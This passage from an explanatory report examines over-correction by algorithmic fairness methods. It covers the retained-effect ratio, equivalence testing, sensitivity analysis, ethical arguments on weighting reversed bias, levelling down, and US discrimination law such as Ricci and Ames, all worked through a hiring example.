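The borderline and strong applicants show why the last step is necessary. With a cut-off of 0.8 and no correction, the borderline applicant is accepted only if A = 1 and the strong applicant is accepted either way, so the base effect on decisions is +0.5. After the correction, the borderline applicant is rejected either way and the strong applicant is accepted only if A = 0. The effect on decisions is then −0.5, although the effect on average probability is zero. With a cut-off of 0.6, the effect on decisions is +0.5 both before and after the correction.

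### The retained-effect ratio

A plot takes up space, and readers may want one number that allows for the size of the original effect. The retained-effect ratio provides it:

R = ATE(Ŷ) / ATE(Y)

R is 1 if the whole base effect remains and 0 if none does. In the hiring example, subtracting six points from every man's score leaves four of the original ten, so R = 0.4. Subtracting 13 leaves −3, so R = −0.3. Any negative value means over-correction, whichever group the data favoured, and a value above 1 means the method increased the base effect.

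The ratio R is most useful when the original effect is large. If a method always removes 1.1 times the original effect, R is −0.1 in every dataset, a pattern that would be hard to see from the raw effects.

R, the ratio of the prediction effect to the base effect, is unreliable when the base effect is close to zero. A base effect of 0.001 and a prediction effect of −0.005 give R = −5, which looks like severe over-correction, though a shift of half a percentage point may not matter. If the base effect is exactly zero, R is undefined. An estimated base effect of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02 may even have the wrong sign, in which case R also has the wrong sign.

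When R is averaged across datasets, a single dataset with a very small base effect can distort the mean. Suppose R is 0.1 in two datasets with large base effects and −5 in a third with almost none. The mean is −1.6, which suggests severe over-correction, even though the method removed 90% of the effect in the two datasets where it was large. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum base effect for calculating R and report the signed effects for datasets that fall below it.

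### Testing whether an effect is small enough

Since no estimate will be exactly zero, an evaluator needs a rule for deciding when a negative effect matters. The usual significance test is a poor rule because it presumes the effect is zero unless the data contradict this, so a large over-correction can pass when there are few data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out the opposite problem in large administrative datasets, where the test will detect any non-zero gap, however trivial.

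*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* uses equivalence testing instead. The evaluator first chooses a band of effects too small to matter, such as −0.02 to +0.02. The test assumes that the effect lies outside this band, and the model passes only if the data provide enough evidence against this. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), amounts to checking whether a 1 − 2α confidence interval for the effect lies entirely inside the band. For the usual α of 5%, that is a 90% interval.

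| Estimated effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Inside ±0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.020 | −0.043 to +0.023 | No | Not shown |
| −0.01 | 0.004 | −0.017 to −0.003 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.05 | 0.010 | −0.066 to −0.034 | Yes | No, wholly outside |

A non-significant result isn't evidence that a method has avoided over-correction. In the top row, for example, the data are compatible with an effect of −0.04. In the middle row, the method has almost certainly over-corrected, but by too little to matter under the chosen band.

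Passing requires more than about 6,800 people, even if the estimated gap is exactly zero. The interval must fit inside ±0.02, and when n people are split into two equal groups, the standard error of the gap is roughly 1/√n.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of software for health insurers, uses this approach to compare error rates between groups of patients, with a band of ±5 percentage points. The audit counts an interval inside the band as equivalence and one wholly outside it as a meaningful disparity, and it treats intervals that straddle an edge separately. Its 95% intervals make equivalence slightly harder to show than 90% intervals would.

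Choosing the tolerance band is a value judgement. An effect of −0.02 on decisions about 5,000 men means 100 fewer favourable decisions than the same men would have received as women. The band can be lopsided, for instance −0.01 to +0.03, if an evaluator thinks an effect in one direction is worse than in the other. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) allows for such bands, but its test starts from the assumption that the disparity is within tolerance. Failing to reject that assumption doesn't show that it is true, just as a non-significant difference from zero doesn't show that the effect is zero.

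The choice of starting assumption depends on who is asking. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where the main worry is a false accusation, from screening, where the main worry is missing a violation. A court deciding whether an employer's software disadvantages men would want certification, while a developer checking the software before release would want screening. Anyone who tests many subgroups also has to expect some false alarms, but the paper's certification test can be combined with a method for limiting them.

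### When the evaluator's counterfactuals are wrong

All of these measures require predictions for people as they would have been with a different value of A. On real data, those predictions come from a fitted causal model, and an error in that model can look like over-correction.

In the hiring example, the formula 50 + 2 × Experience − 6A has a prediction effect of exactly zero, because being male adds three years of experience and 2 × 3 − 6 = 0. An evaluator who wrongly estimates the difference at 2.5 years will calculate 2 × 2.5 − 6 = −1 and report a reversal. An evaluator who estimates it at 3.5 years will calculate +1 and report under-correction for the same formula.

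The evaluator can find the offset, here −6, without a causal model by changing the input for A and holding the features fixed. Only the effect carried through experience has to be estimated with a causal model. Reporting the two separately shows readers how much of an apparent reversal depends on assumptions.

For the real datasets in the FairPFN tests, Robertson and colleagues used DoWhy, a software library for causal inference. Given their assumed graph, DoWhy automatically searched for the model that best predicted each variable from its causes. A model that predicts well can still be wrong about the effect of changing the protected attribute A. The average effects they report are so close to zero that a small error in the fitted models could change the sign.

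The estimated effect of race can depend more on the choice of causal graph than on how well the model fits the data. Rho and colleagues used an algorithm to learn a graph from the COMPAS data and ruled out arrows that contradicted background knowledge. The resulting graph had no causal path from race to the risk score, which alone made the direct and indirect effects of race zero. Their model therefore attributed the whole gap, between 23 and 28 percentage points, to spurious paths. Mahajan used a different graph and attributed 15.4 points of a 32.6-point racial gap to direct discrimination. The two analyses examined different predictions and comparison groups, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

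A fairness method that lowered Black defendants' risk scores would look like a partial remedy under Mahajan's graph, but it would create a causal effect where none had existed under the graph that Rho and colleagues used. Confidence intervals that assume one graph is correct don't account for this disagreement.

### Sensitivity analysis

An evaluator who can't rule out a hidden common cause can use sensitivity analysis to find how strong that cause would have to be to change the verdict. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer and describes the classical version in four steps. The analyst assumes a strength for the hidden cause, estimates the average treatment effect given that strength, repeats this over a range of strengths to find where the effect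 would disappear, and asks an expert whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

For over-correction, the analyst looks for the strength at which the sign changes. Take the earlier case in which men lead by 13 points, perhaps partly because of better schools in their home town, and suppose that an employer subtracts 12 from every man's predicted score. If s points of the lead come from schools, then

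base effect = 13 − s

prediction effect = 13 − s − 12 = 1 − s

If s = 0, the employer has under-corrected by one point. If s is between 1 and 13, the employer has over-corrected. The finding of under-correction is therefore fragile, because it holds only if schools and everything like them account for less than one point. Had the employer subtracted six points, the prediction effect would be 7 − s, and the same finding would hold for any s below 7.

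*Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) sorts methods into those that look for such a breaking point and those that calculate the range of effects possible at a given strength of confounding. It measures that strength with a number between −1 and +1 that reflects how much of the association between cause and outcome is not causal. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) puts more weight on interpretability, quoting the economist James Heckman's view that sensitivity analysis would have more influence if it used economically interpretable models. In the hiring case, an expert can judge whether schools are worth more than one point, but would struggle to judge an abstract parameter.

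Kilbertus and colleagues adapted the idea to counterfactual fairness. They built a predictor of law students' grades that was fair under a causal model without hidden confounding. Then they assumed that something unmeasured affected both undergraduate grades and admission test scores, recalculated each student's counterfactual, and measured how much the prediction changed. The predictor was no longer fair under the confounded model, but it was less unfair than two ordinary predictors at every strength of confounding they tried. The same was true in a survey of British health service staff. The comparison is a little loose, because they scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair predictor's output rather than by how much their own predictions changed under the counterfactual.

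Their measure squares each student's change, so it can't show whether hidden confounding makes a fair predictor over-correct or under-correct. Leaving out the square would show which, using the same calculations.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects, keeping the sign of each effect. A parameter Γ limits how much the hidden cause may differ between people who belong to a group and people whom an intervention assigns to it, and Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In synthetic data, the bounds contained the true effects when Γ was large enough, while estimates that ignored the hidden cause were wrong.

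One of their synthetic datasets allows a check for over-correction. The bounds are averages over five runs:

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | +0.06 to +0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fairness training that ignores hidden confounding | +0.05 to +0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fairness training that allows for it | 0.00 to +0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

On average, training that ignored the hidden cause left both effects with their original signs, so it under-corrected. But the direct effect varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it may have changed sign in some of them. A single dataset can't show whether under-correction or over-correction is more common.

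If the bounds include zero, the data and assumptions don't determine the direction, so an evaluator shouldn't report either over-correction or under-correction. More data may not help, because the intervals that Rho and colleagues calculate reflect both limited data and uncertainty about causal facts that no amount of the same kind of data could settle. Only the uncertainty from limited data shrinks as the dataset grows.

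Calculating bounds used to require a new computation for every dataset and every assumed strength, so analysts often ran a sensitivity analysis only as a final check. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) trained a PFN, the same type of model as FairPFN, to output lower and upper bounds in one pass for any strength the user enters. The model is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, which makes it practical to draw the whole curve and see where the sign becomes uncertain. They did not design it for fairness audits. It adjusts for the other variables the user supplies, so an evaluator who wants the total effect of sex would have to leave out mediators such as experience. Its bounds also depend on the prior that generates its synthetic training data, and Melnychuk and colleagues have shown that such a prior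 can bias other PFNs' causal estimates.

Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 standard fairness datasets for three problems besides hidden common causes: a recorded outcome that is a poor proxy for the real one, data on only some of the relevant people, and decision-maker policies that affect the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates influence who repays. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. Realistic amounts of them could make the bounds on common fairness measures too wide to be informative. Simple gaps in favourable predictions were the most robust, and measures that depend on the recorded outcome in more complicated ways were less so. The base effect is also an effect on the recorded outcome, so if biased performance reviews stand in for employees' real quality, an evaluator may get the prediction effect right but compare it with the wrong base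 effect.

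## Should over-correction count as much as under-correction?

Suppose the employer in the hiring example must choose between two corrections. One leaves the average man three points ahead of an equally able woman, and the other leaves him three points behind. If the right gap is zero, both corrections miss it by the same amount. Whether they are equally bad is an ethical question, and the answer affects how strong a correction should be and which fairness method looks best.

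Philosophers have argued about a similar question since the early 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001) defines affirmative action as positive steps to increase the representation of women and minorities in areas that historically excluded them. The most disputed steps are preferences for these groups in hiring and admissions. The comparison with over-correction is imperfect because these preferences are deliberate, whereas over-correction is usually accidental.

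### Equal weight

The simplest view is that everyone has the same claim not to be disadvantaged by a protected attribute, so a man who loses three points for his sex suffers the same wrong as a woman who loses three for hers. Žliobaitė and colleagues call reverse discrimination "undesirable as well". The philosopher Lisa Newton argued in 1973 that employers who favour women and Black people violate "the public equality which defines citizenship", just as earlier discrimination did.

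The related principle in American legal theory is anticlassification. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, describes it as the belief that the Constitution protects individuals, not groups, and so bars racial classifications except as a remedy for specific wrongdoing. This principle restricts the means of a correction as well as its result. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* sets out a version in which two people who differ only in a protected attribute must get the same decision. The formula 50 + 2 × Experience − 6A breaks this rule, so a strict supporter of anticlassification would reject it even though its prediction effect is zero.

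Ignoring the attribute can also be unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of women, who typically commit fewer violent crimes in the future than men with similar criminal histories. Risk scores that ignore sex can therefore overestimate the danger women pose, so Wisconsin has adopted sex-specific tools.

Researchers can adopt equal weights without discussing them, as Robertson and colleagues do when they compare methods by mean absolute effect.

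Critics of weighting over-correction and under-correction equally argue that effects of the same size can do different amounts of harm. A woman who loses three points may already have lost out at school and in earlier jobs because of her sex, while a man who loses three points may have benefited from his. Mary Anne Warren used this argument in 1977 to defend preferences for women. She thought that a man whose career these preferences set back had probably gained from sexism at other times, or would later.

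One reply draws on George Sher, who argued that a preference meant to cancel unfair advantages has to fit applicants' varied backgrounds, which a blanket preference for women or Black people does not. Taking an extra three points from every man likewise ignores that some men have had fewer advantages than some women.

### Less weight for over-correction

Warren's argument supports treating under-correction as the worse error, because it adds to an existing disadvantage. Antisubordination, the main rival to anticlassification, supports the same conclusion. Siegel describes it as the view that racial stratification is the wrong, rather than classification itself. She quotes Martin Luther King, who wrote in 1964 that a man who starts a race 300 years after another would have to perform "some impossible feat" to catch up. The two principles may differ less in court than in theory. *The Measure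 and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites Balkin and Siegel's *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (2003) among works arguing that judges often care about stratification even when they formally apply anticlassification.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises several philosophers' defences of preferences. Judith Jarvis Thomson saw them as redress for past exclusion from the workplace. Thomas Nagel argued that they could do social good without violating justice, because he thought the whole system of tying economic rewards to credentials was indefensible. James Rachels believed that some white applicants had better qualifications only because they had not faced the obstacles that Black applicants had. He admitted that preferences might be unjust to some white people, but thought that having none would be unjust to Black people.

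Critics such as Robert Simon and Alan Goldman replied that preferences help and burden the wrong individuals. The women and minority applicants who benefit have good credentials, so past wrongs probably harmed them least, and the young white men who lose out are probably least responsible for those wrongs.

Goldman held that jobs should normally go to the most competent applicants. But he thought that this rule can compound injustice when opportunities are unequal elsewhere, and that temporary departures from it are justified if they make opportunities more equal.

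This exception does little to justify accidental over-correction. It covers measured and targeted preferences, but nobody chooses the size of a modelling error or checks that it helps the people with the strongest claims. An employer who believes women should have a three-point preference can make −3 the target and defend it openly. Error is then measured from −3, so a result of −8 is still five points too far.

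Another reason to discount over-correction is that the recorded outcome may hide part of the disadvantage. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, discuss systems that use health care costs to measure how ill patients are. Minority patients often have less access to care, so they cost less than other equally ill patients and the systems underestimate their needs. Suppose Black patients are sicker than white patients but cost the same on average. The base effect of race on cost could then be zero, and a fairness method would have nothing to correct. A model that gave Black patients higher scores would appear to have created an effect, although its scores would be closer to their real needs.

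Recorded outcomes can be biased in the other direction too. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* notes that police monitor minority communities more closely, which raises their arrest rates. The effect of race on recorded arrests therefore includes the effect of policing, so a method that removes the entire effect of race needs no extra correction for that bias. Anyone who wants to discount over-correction because of mismeasurement needs evidence about how the specific outcome was recorded.

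### More weight for over-correction

Over-correction might instead be the worse error because the developer creates a new harm. Past recruiters gave men their original advantage, but the correction is what puts men behind. The wrong is greater if the developer knows that a method tends to overshoot and releases it anyway. The philosopher Carl Cohen accepted that deliberate preferences might serve "terribly important objectives", but he still considered them an impermissible means.

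One objection is that a developer who releases an under-correcting model also causes harm. The model, not the past recruiters, will score next year's applicants, and women will lose jobs if it leaves men four points ahead. Defenders of the distinction can answer that this developer has reduced women's disadvantage from ten points to four, whereas a developer who over-corrects has given men a new disadvantage. That answer is convincing only if the alternative was to make no correction. If both developers could have used a method that left no gap, both have caused avoidable harm.

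Another argument concerns trust. Siegel finds a third principle, which she calls antibalkanization, in the opinions of moderate Supreme Court justices. These justices worry about social divisions and accept race-conscious measures only within limits they think will prevent resentment. On this view, a reversal could turn people against fairness methods in general, including those that work. It could also expose an employer to legal claims, although the rules differ between countries.

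Leaving discrimination in place can also destroy trust. Siegel observes that a promotion test that excludes nearly all minority candidates can be divisive if it does not plainly test skills the job requires. She also asks whether keeping race out of sight preserves the existing racial order. Supporters of the trust argument could reply that a reversal will cause more resentment because it is new and the organisation's own correction produced it. That claim about how people react would need evidence from surveys or experiments.

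### From weights to the size of a correction

People who disagree about these arguments can express their views as two numbers. Let r be the effect that remains after correction, and suppose that the base effect was positive. Each unit of under-correction costs a, and each unit of over-correction costs b:

loss = a × r, if r is positive

loss = b × |r|, if r is negative

Equal weight means a = b. An employer who considers under-correction three times as bad would use a = 3 and b = 1.

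If the employer knew the base effect exactly, the best choice would be to subtract exactly that amount, whatever the weights. The weights matter because the base effect is uncertain. Call its true value β and the amount subtracted c, so that r = β − c. The expected loss is

E[loss] = a × E[max(β − c, 0)] + b × E[max(c − β, 0)]

Now suppose that the employer subtracts slightly more, by an amount δ. If β is above c, the extra correction reduces the loss by aδ. If β is below c, it increases the loss by bδ. The expected change is therefore

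δ × [b × P(β < c) − a × P(β > c)]

At the best value of c, the expression in brackets is zero. Since P(β > c) = 1 − P(β < c), this gives

P(β < c) = a / (a + b)

The remaining effect is negative whenever β is below c, so the best correction makes the effect negative with probability a/(a + b). The last column of the table applies this to the hiring example, assuming β is normally distributed with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 2.

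| Cost of under-correction to over-correction (a to b) | Probability of over-correction | Points to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 8.7 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 11.3 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 12.6 |

An employer who weights under-correction three times as heavily as over-correction should accept over-correction in 75% of cases. This employer subtracts only 1.3 points more than one who weights them equally. More data would shrink the difference, and if the standard deviation fell to 0.5, the employer would subtract 10.3 points.

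Unequal weights therefore justify a margin for error but not a lasting preference. They also shouldn't be used to allow for disadvantage that the recorded outcome misses. If the outcome misses two points of women's disadvantage, the employer should subtract two more points, however precise the estimate is. An allowance made through the weights would shrink as the data grew, even though the outcome would still miss those two points.

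The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the effect. Someone who thinks any reversal is wrong in itself can add a fixed penalty for reversals. With both weights set to 1 and a fixed penalty equal to two points of effect, the employer in the table would subtract about 9.1 points, and the probability of over-correction would fall from 50% to 32%.

### Comparing two finished methods

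Users cannot always set the size of a correction. FairPFN, for example, outputs only its final predictions, so an employer can only accept them or use another method. Suppose researchers test two methods on five datasets with positive base effects. Method P leaves an effect of 0 in four datasets and −0.10 in the fifth, while Method Q leaves +0.03 in all five.

| Criterion (lower is better) | P | Q | Better method |
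|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute effect | 0.02 | 0.03 | P |
| Largest absolute effect | 0.10 | 0.03 | Q |
| Mean squared effect | 0.0020 | 0.0009 | Q |
| Mean loss, a = 3 and b = 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | P |
| Mean loss, a = 1 and b = 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Q |

P's mean loss is 0.10b / 5 = 0.02b, and Q's is 0.03a. P's is higher if over-correction counts more than 1.5 times as much as under-correction.

Suppose each dataset comes from a different employer, which makes decisions about 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Under P, men at one employer receive 100 fewer favourable decisions than they would have received as women. Under Q, women at each employer receive 30 fewer than they would have received as men, or 150 in total. The mean absolute effect is smaller under P because fewer decisions are affected in total, but the largest effect is greater under P because they are all at one employer.

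Neither method's average is a good guide for an employer whose data resemble the fifth dataset. That employer is choosing between −0.10 and +0.03, and Q is better unless under-correction counts more than 3.3 times as much as over-correction of the same size. These numbers are invented, but FairPFN also tended to over-correct in a recognisable group of datasets, those with the largest base effects.

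### Levelling down

Two corrections can leave the same prediction effect and still have very different consequences. Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores above 65, and the average woman scores 60 and the average man 70. The employer can reduce the prediction effect to zero by either subtracting ten points from men's scores or adding ten points to women's. With the first correction, neither of these applicants gets an interview, while with the second, both do.

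Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term "levelling down" for corrections that make a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They imagine software that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital could reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which would catch more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remained, the hospital could close it by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk. Doctors would then miss more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient would benefit.

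Common fairness measures require two groups to have equal rates but do not specify what the rate should be. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions, so the most accurate solution often raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. They also point out that researchers usually report only the gap between groups, which hides the fall in one group's rate.

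They object that levelling down harms people unnecessarily, can stigmatise the groups involved and wastes a chance to reduce real inequality. It also conflicts with most theories of distributive justice. A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, could see some good in it, but most egalitarians also care how well off people are. One of their historical examples is Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them.

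Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified. A college that spends heavily on men's sports may have to cut that budget because it cannot afford to spend the same on women's. Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon temporarily stopped issuing all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as a challenge to their unequal status. The researchers think such reasons rarely apply to machine learning, where levelling down is mostly unintentional.

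Their argument affects how much over-correction should count, because the case for discounting men's losses depends largely on the benefit to women and fails when nobody benefits. If the hospital reverses the gap by missing more cancers among white patients, the reversal should count in full. If it does so by finding more cancers among Black patients, the only downside is extra scans, and a low weight is reasonable. An evaluator therefore needs each group's results as well as the protected attribute's effect.

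Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring every group to reach a minimum rate instead of requiring equal rates. When they raised the minimum on the Adult training data, women's rate of favourable predictions rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. The gap closed without reversing, though they measured a difference between groups rather than a causal effect. This approach typically reduces accuracy more than requiring equal rates does.

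### What should change the weights?

Whether the two errors should count equally depends first on whether places are limited. Žliobaitė and colleagues contrast scholarships, jobs and university places, which often go to a fixed number of applicants, with credit, which a bank can offer to everyone who qualifies. When places are fixed, giving a woman a place through a correction takes one from a man, so both errors deprive someone of a place. Weighting the errors differently then requires another reason, such as evidence of other disadvantages. When places are not fixed, the developer may be able to help women without taking anything from men.

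High stakes alone do not favour either error, because they raise both a and b, and doubling both leaves the best correction unchanged. They make it worth spending more on data, which reduces the risk of both errors. The ratio of a to b changes only if one group suffers more from the same loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues use facial recognition to show that the harm from each error depends on the context. A false match can lead police to arrest an innocent person, while a missed match in a system that monitors visa conditions can put someone at risk of deportation. An employer or agency should therefore not copy its weights from a different use.

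Some errors are also harder to reverse. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies decisions whose results are visible only for the people accepted. A bank, for instance, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If its threshold is too high for a minority group, it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its new data will not reveal the mistake.

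Over-correction can hide good male applicants in the same way. But an employer that used to favour men probably has many records of how they performed, so it may notice this mistake sooner. That would be a reason to give under-correction more weight, but Yang and colleagues did not compare the two errors. Their remedy could help with either error. A bank can occasionally accept people slightly below its threshold, or offer a small loan first, and an employer can offer an internship.

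It also matters who bears the error. In the model of discrimination that Žliobaitė and colleagues use, bias changes decisions only for people near the threshold. Over-correction also affects only people near the threshold, so the strongest male applicants still get jobs and borderline men lose them. Some of those men may have had few advantages, and if many employers use the same software, the same men may be rejected repeatedly. But borderline women face the same problem when a model under-corrects. Concentrated errors of both kinds should therefore be avoided, but the concentration doesn't make either kind worse than the other.

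### The cost in accuracy

Reducing the effect to zero can also make decisions worse in other ways. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* demonstrates this with a simulated college that has 100,000 applicants and limited places. Race influences applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation and their test scores. The college sees only race and test score. The value of admitting an applicant with characteristics x is

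u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × 1(x is in the target group)

The last term is 1 for members of an underrepresented group and 0 for everyone else, and λ measures how much the college values diversity. For each causal definition of fairness they tested, the researchers found another policy that produced both more graduates and more students from the target group. Anyone who values graduation would prefer that policy, whether they are neutral about diversity or want more of it. The researchers also prove that, under mild conditions, most of these definitions have this problem for almost every possible population of applicants.

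Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it forced the college to admit students by lottery. It requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal their average chance across the test scores they could have had if their race had been different. For the applicants with the highest chance, the average can be that high only if every one of those scores gives the same chance, because nobody has a higher one. In the simulation any score was possible, so everyone had to have the same chance of admission.

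The college does not need a lottery when race changes every applicant's score by the same amount, because it can use separate thresholds that differ by that amount. The effect is also uniform in the hiring example, so the employer can subtract ten points. The researchers expect such uniform effects to be rare. A lottery is also unnecessary if the aim is only an average effect of zero.

The researchers suggest choosing the policy with the best expected outcomes and counting diversity as one of those outcomes. The size and sign of the remaining effect then depend on λ, the weight given to diversity. If λ is zero, the college admits the applicants most likely to graduate, whatever their race. If λ is above 1, every applicant from the target group ranks ahead of everyone else. They acknowledge that it is hard to predict the effects of decisions and to find out what people value.

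This approach lets a college accept some under-correction or over-correction in return for more graduates. People who believe every applicant has a right not to be disadvantaged by race may reject that trade-off, even if the college would also admit more students from the underrepresented group.

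## How does discrimination law treat a correction that goes too far?

American courts ask whether an employer treated someone differently because of a protected attribute, or used a practice that hurt one group without a good business reason. They do not test whether the attribute's total effect on scores is zero, so a correction that removes the effect exactly can still break the law by failing the first test, and one that overshoots may pass both.

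### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on discrimination at work, prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats a person less favourably because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact requires no intent. It occurs when a neutral practice, such as a written test, falls more heavily on one group and the employer cannot justify it as a business necessity. Even if the employer can justify it, the employer is liable if it refused an alternative that met its needs with less impact.

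*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar distinction in European Union law between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than a person in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, such as requiring all recruits to be over 180 cm tall.

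Three scoring formulas for the hiring example show how these categories differ from over-correction. The man and the woman in the table each have eight years of experience.

| Formula | Prediction effect | Man's score | Woman's score | Man's likely claim under Title VII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 2 × Experience − 6A | 0 | 60 | 66 | Disparate treatment |
| 50 + 2 × Experience − 9A | −3 | 57 | 66 | Disparate treatment |
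| 80 − Experience | −3 | 72 | 72 | Disparate impact |

If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 65, the woman gets an interview under the first formula and the man does not, although they differ only in sex. He has the same plausible claim of disparate treatment under both formulas, even though only the second over-corrects.

The third formula does not use sex as an input. It over-corrects by penalising experience, which men have more of. A woman with the same record would get the same score, so the man would have to claim disparate impact. The employer would then struggle to explain why experience should count against anyone. It could more easily defend a model that gave extra weight to a relevant skill more common among women.

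FairPFN reads the protected attribute of each new person, so it resembles the first two formulas.

Title VII also bans employers from adjusting the results of employment-related tests by race or sex. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) think that using different cut-offs for different groups would violate this ban. A court would first have to decide whether a model's prediction counts as a test result.

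An accurate group average is not a defence either. Ho and Xiang note that the Supreme Court refused to let a pension plan charge women more, even though women lived five years longer on average. The offset of −6 has the same weakness, because it assumes that each man gained three years of experience from being a man.

### Good intentions and strong evidence

*Ricci* began when 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took promotion exams. Under the city's rules, the ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were all white, and of the nine eligible for captain, seven were white and two were Hispanic. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have won promotion then sued.

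The Supreme Court ruled for them, finding that the city had discarded the results because the higher scorers were white, even if it meant well. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The justices chose this standard as a compromise between requiring proof of an actual violation and accepting a good-faith belief.

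On New Haven's captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates. Federal guidelines treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, and the Black and Hispanic pass rates were below 60% of the white rate. That was enough to begin a disparate-impact case, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative, and it lacked such evidence for either.

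Under the ruling, an over-correction would be hard to defend as accidental, because the developer intended the formula to use sex, even if nobody intended to disadvantage men. An employer would have a better defence if it had strong evidence that its uncorrected model was unlawful, but that evidence would support removing the unlawful disparity, not reversing it. FairPFN users would find this defence hard to make, because the model's output does not include how much of an effect it found or removed.

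The timing of a correction may matter too. The Supreme Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. New Haven's test designers had deliberately oversampled minority firefighters in their job analyses, and the justices did not object. Ho and Xiang argue that developers may therefore be able to refine an algorithm to reduce disparate impact, perhaps even after deployment. The firefighters had spent months and considerable money preparing for a particular exam, whereas the people an algorithm scores may have made no such investment.

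### Claims by the previously favoured group

A man who loses out to an over-correction faces no higher burden of proof than a woman would. The Supreme Court settled this unanimously in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that a state agency had denied her a promotion and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against a majority. The justices rejected this requirement because Title VII protects "any individual". They sent the case back without deciding whether the agency had discriminated.

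*Ames* concerned disparate treatment, so it helps a man more if the formula he challenges uses sex as an input than if the formula is neutral. He would still have to prove that the employer treated him worse because of his sex, but a formula that uses sex could be strong evidence of that.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) is further from the hiring example because it concerned university admissions under the Constitution and Title VI, which bars discrimination by recipients of federal funds. The Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had used race unlawfully. *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education* (Anderson, 2024), a report for Congress, summarises the Court's reasons: the universities' diversity goals were too vague for a court to measure, their programmes had no end date, and they used race to disadvantage and stereotype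 some applicants.

The majority called admissions "zero-sum", meaning that a benefit for some applicants necessarily disadvantages others. By that reasoning, an employer with a fixed number of jobs disadvantages men whether it adds points to women's scores or subtracts them from men's.

A causal method avoids one of the criticisms, since it has a measurable goal and a natural stopping point, which is the removal of an estimated effect. Over-correction weakens this defence because the developer has gone past the stopping point and can no longer say that the method only removes an existing advantage.

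### Federal and state enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, said it would end investigations of disparate-impact complaints, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott to its chair. The Justice Department links the policy change to Executive Order 14281, which rejects liability that presumes discrimination from unequal outcomes. In December 2025, the department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations, reasoning that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination.

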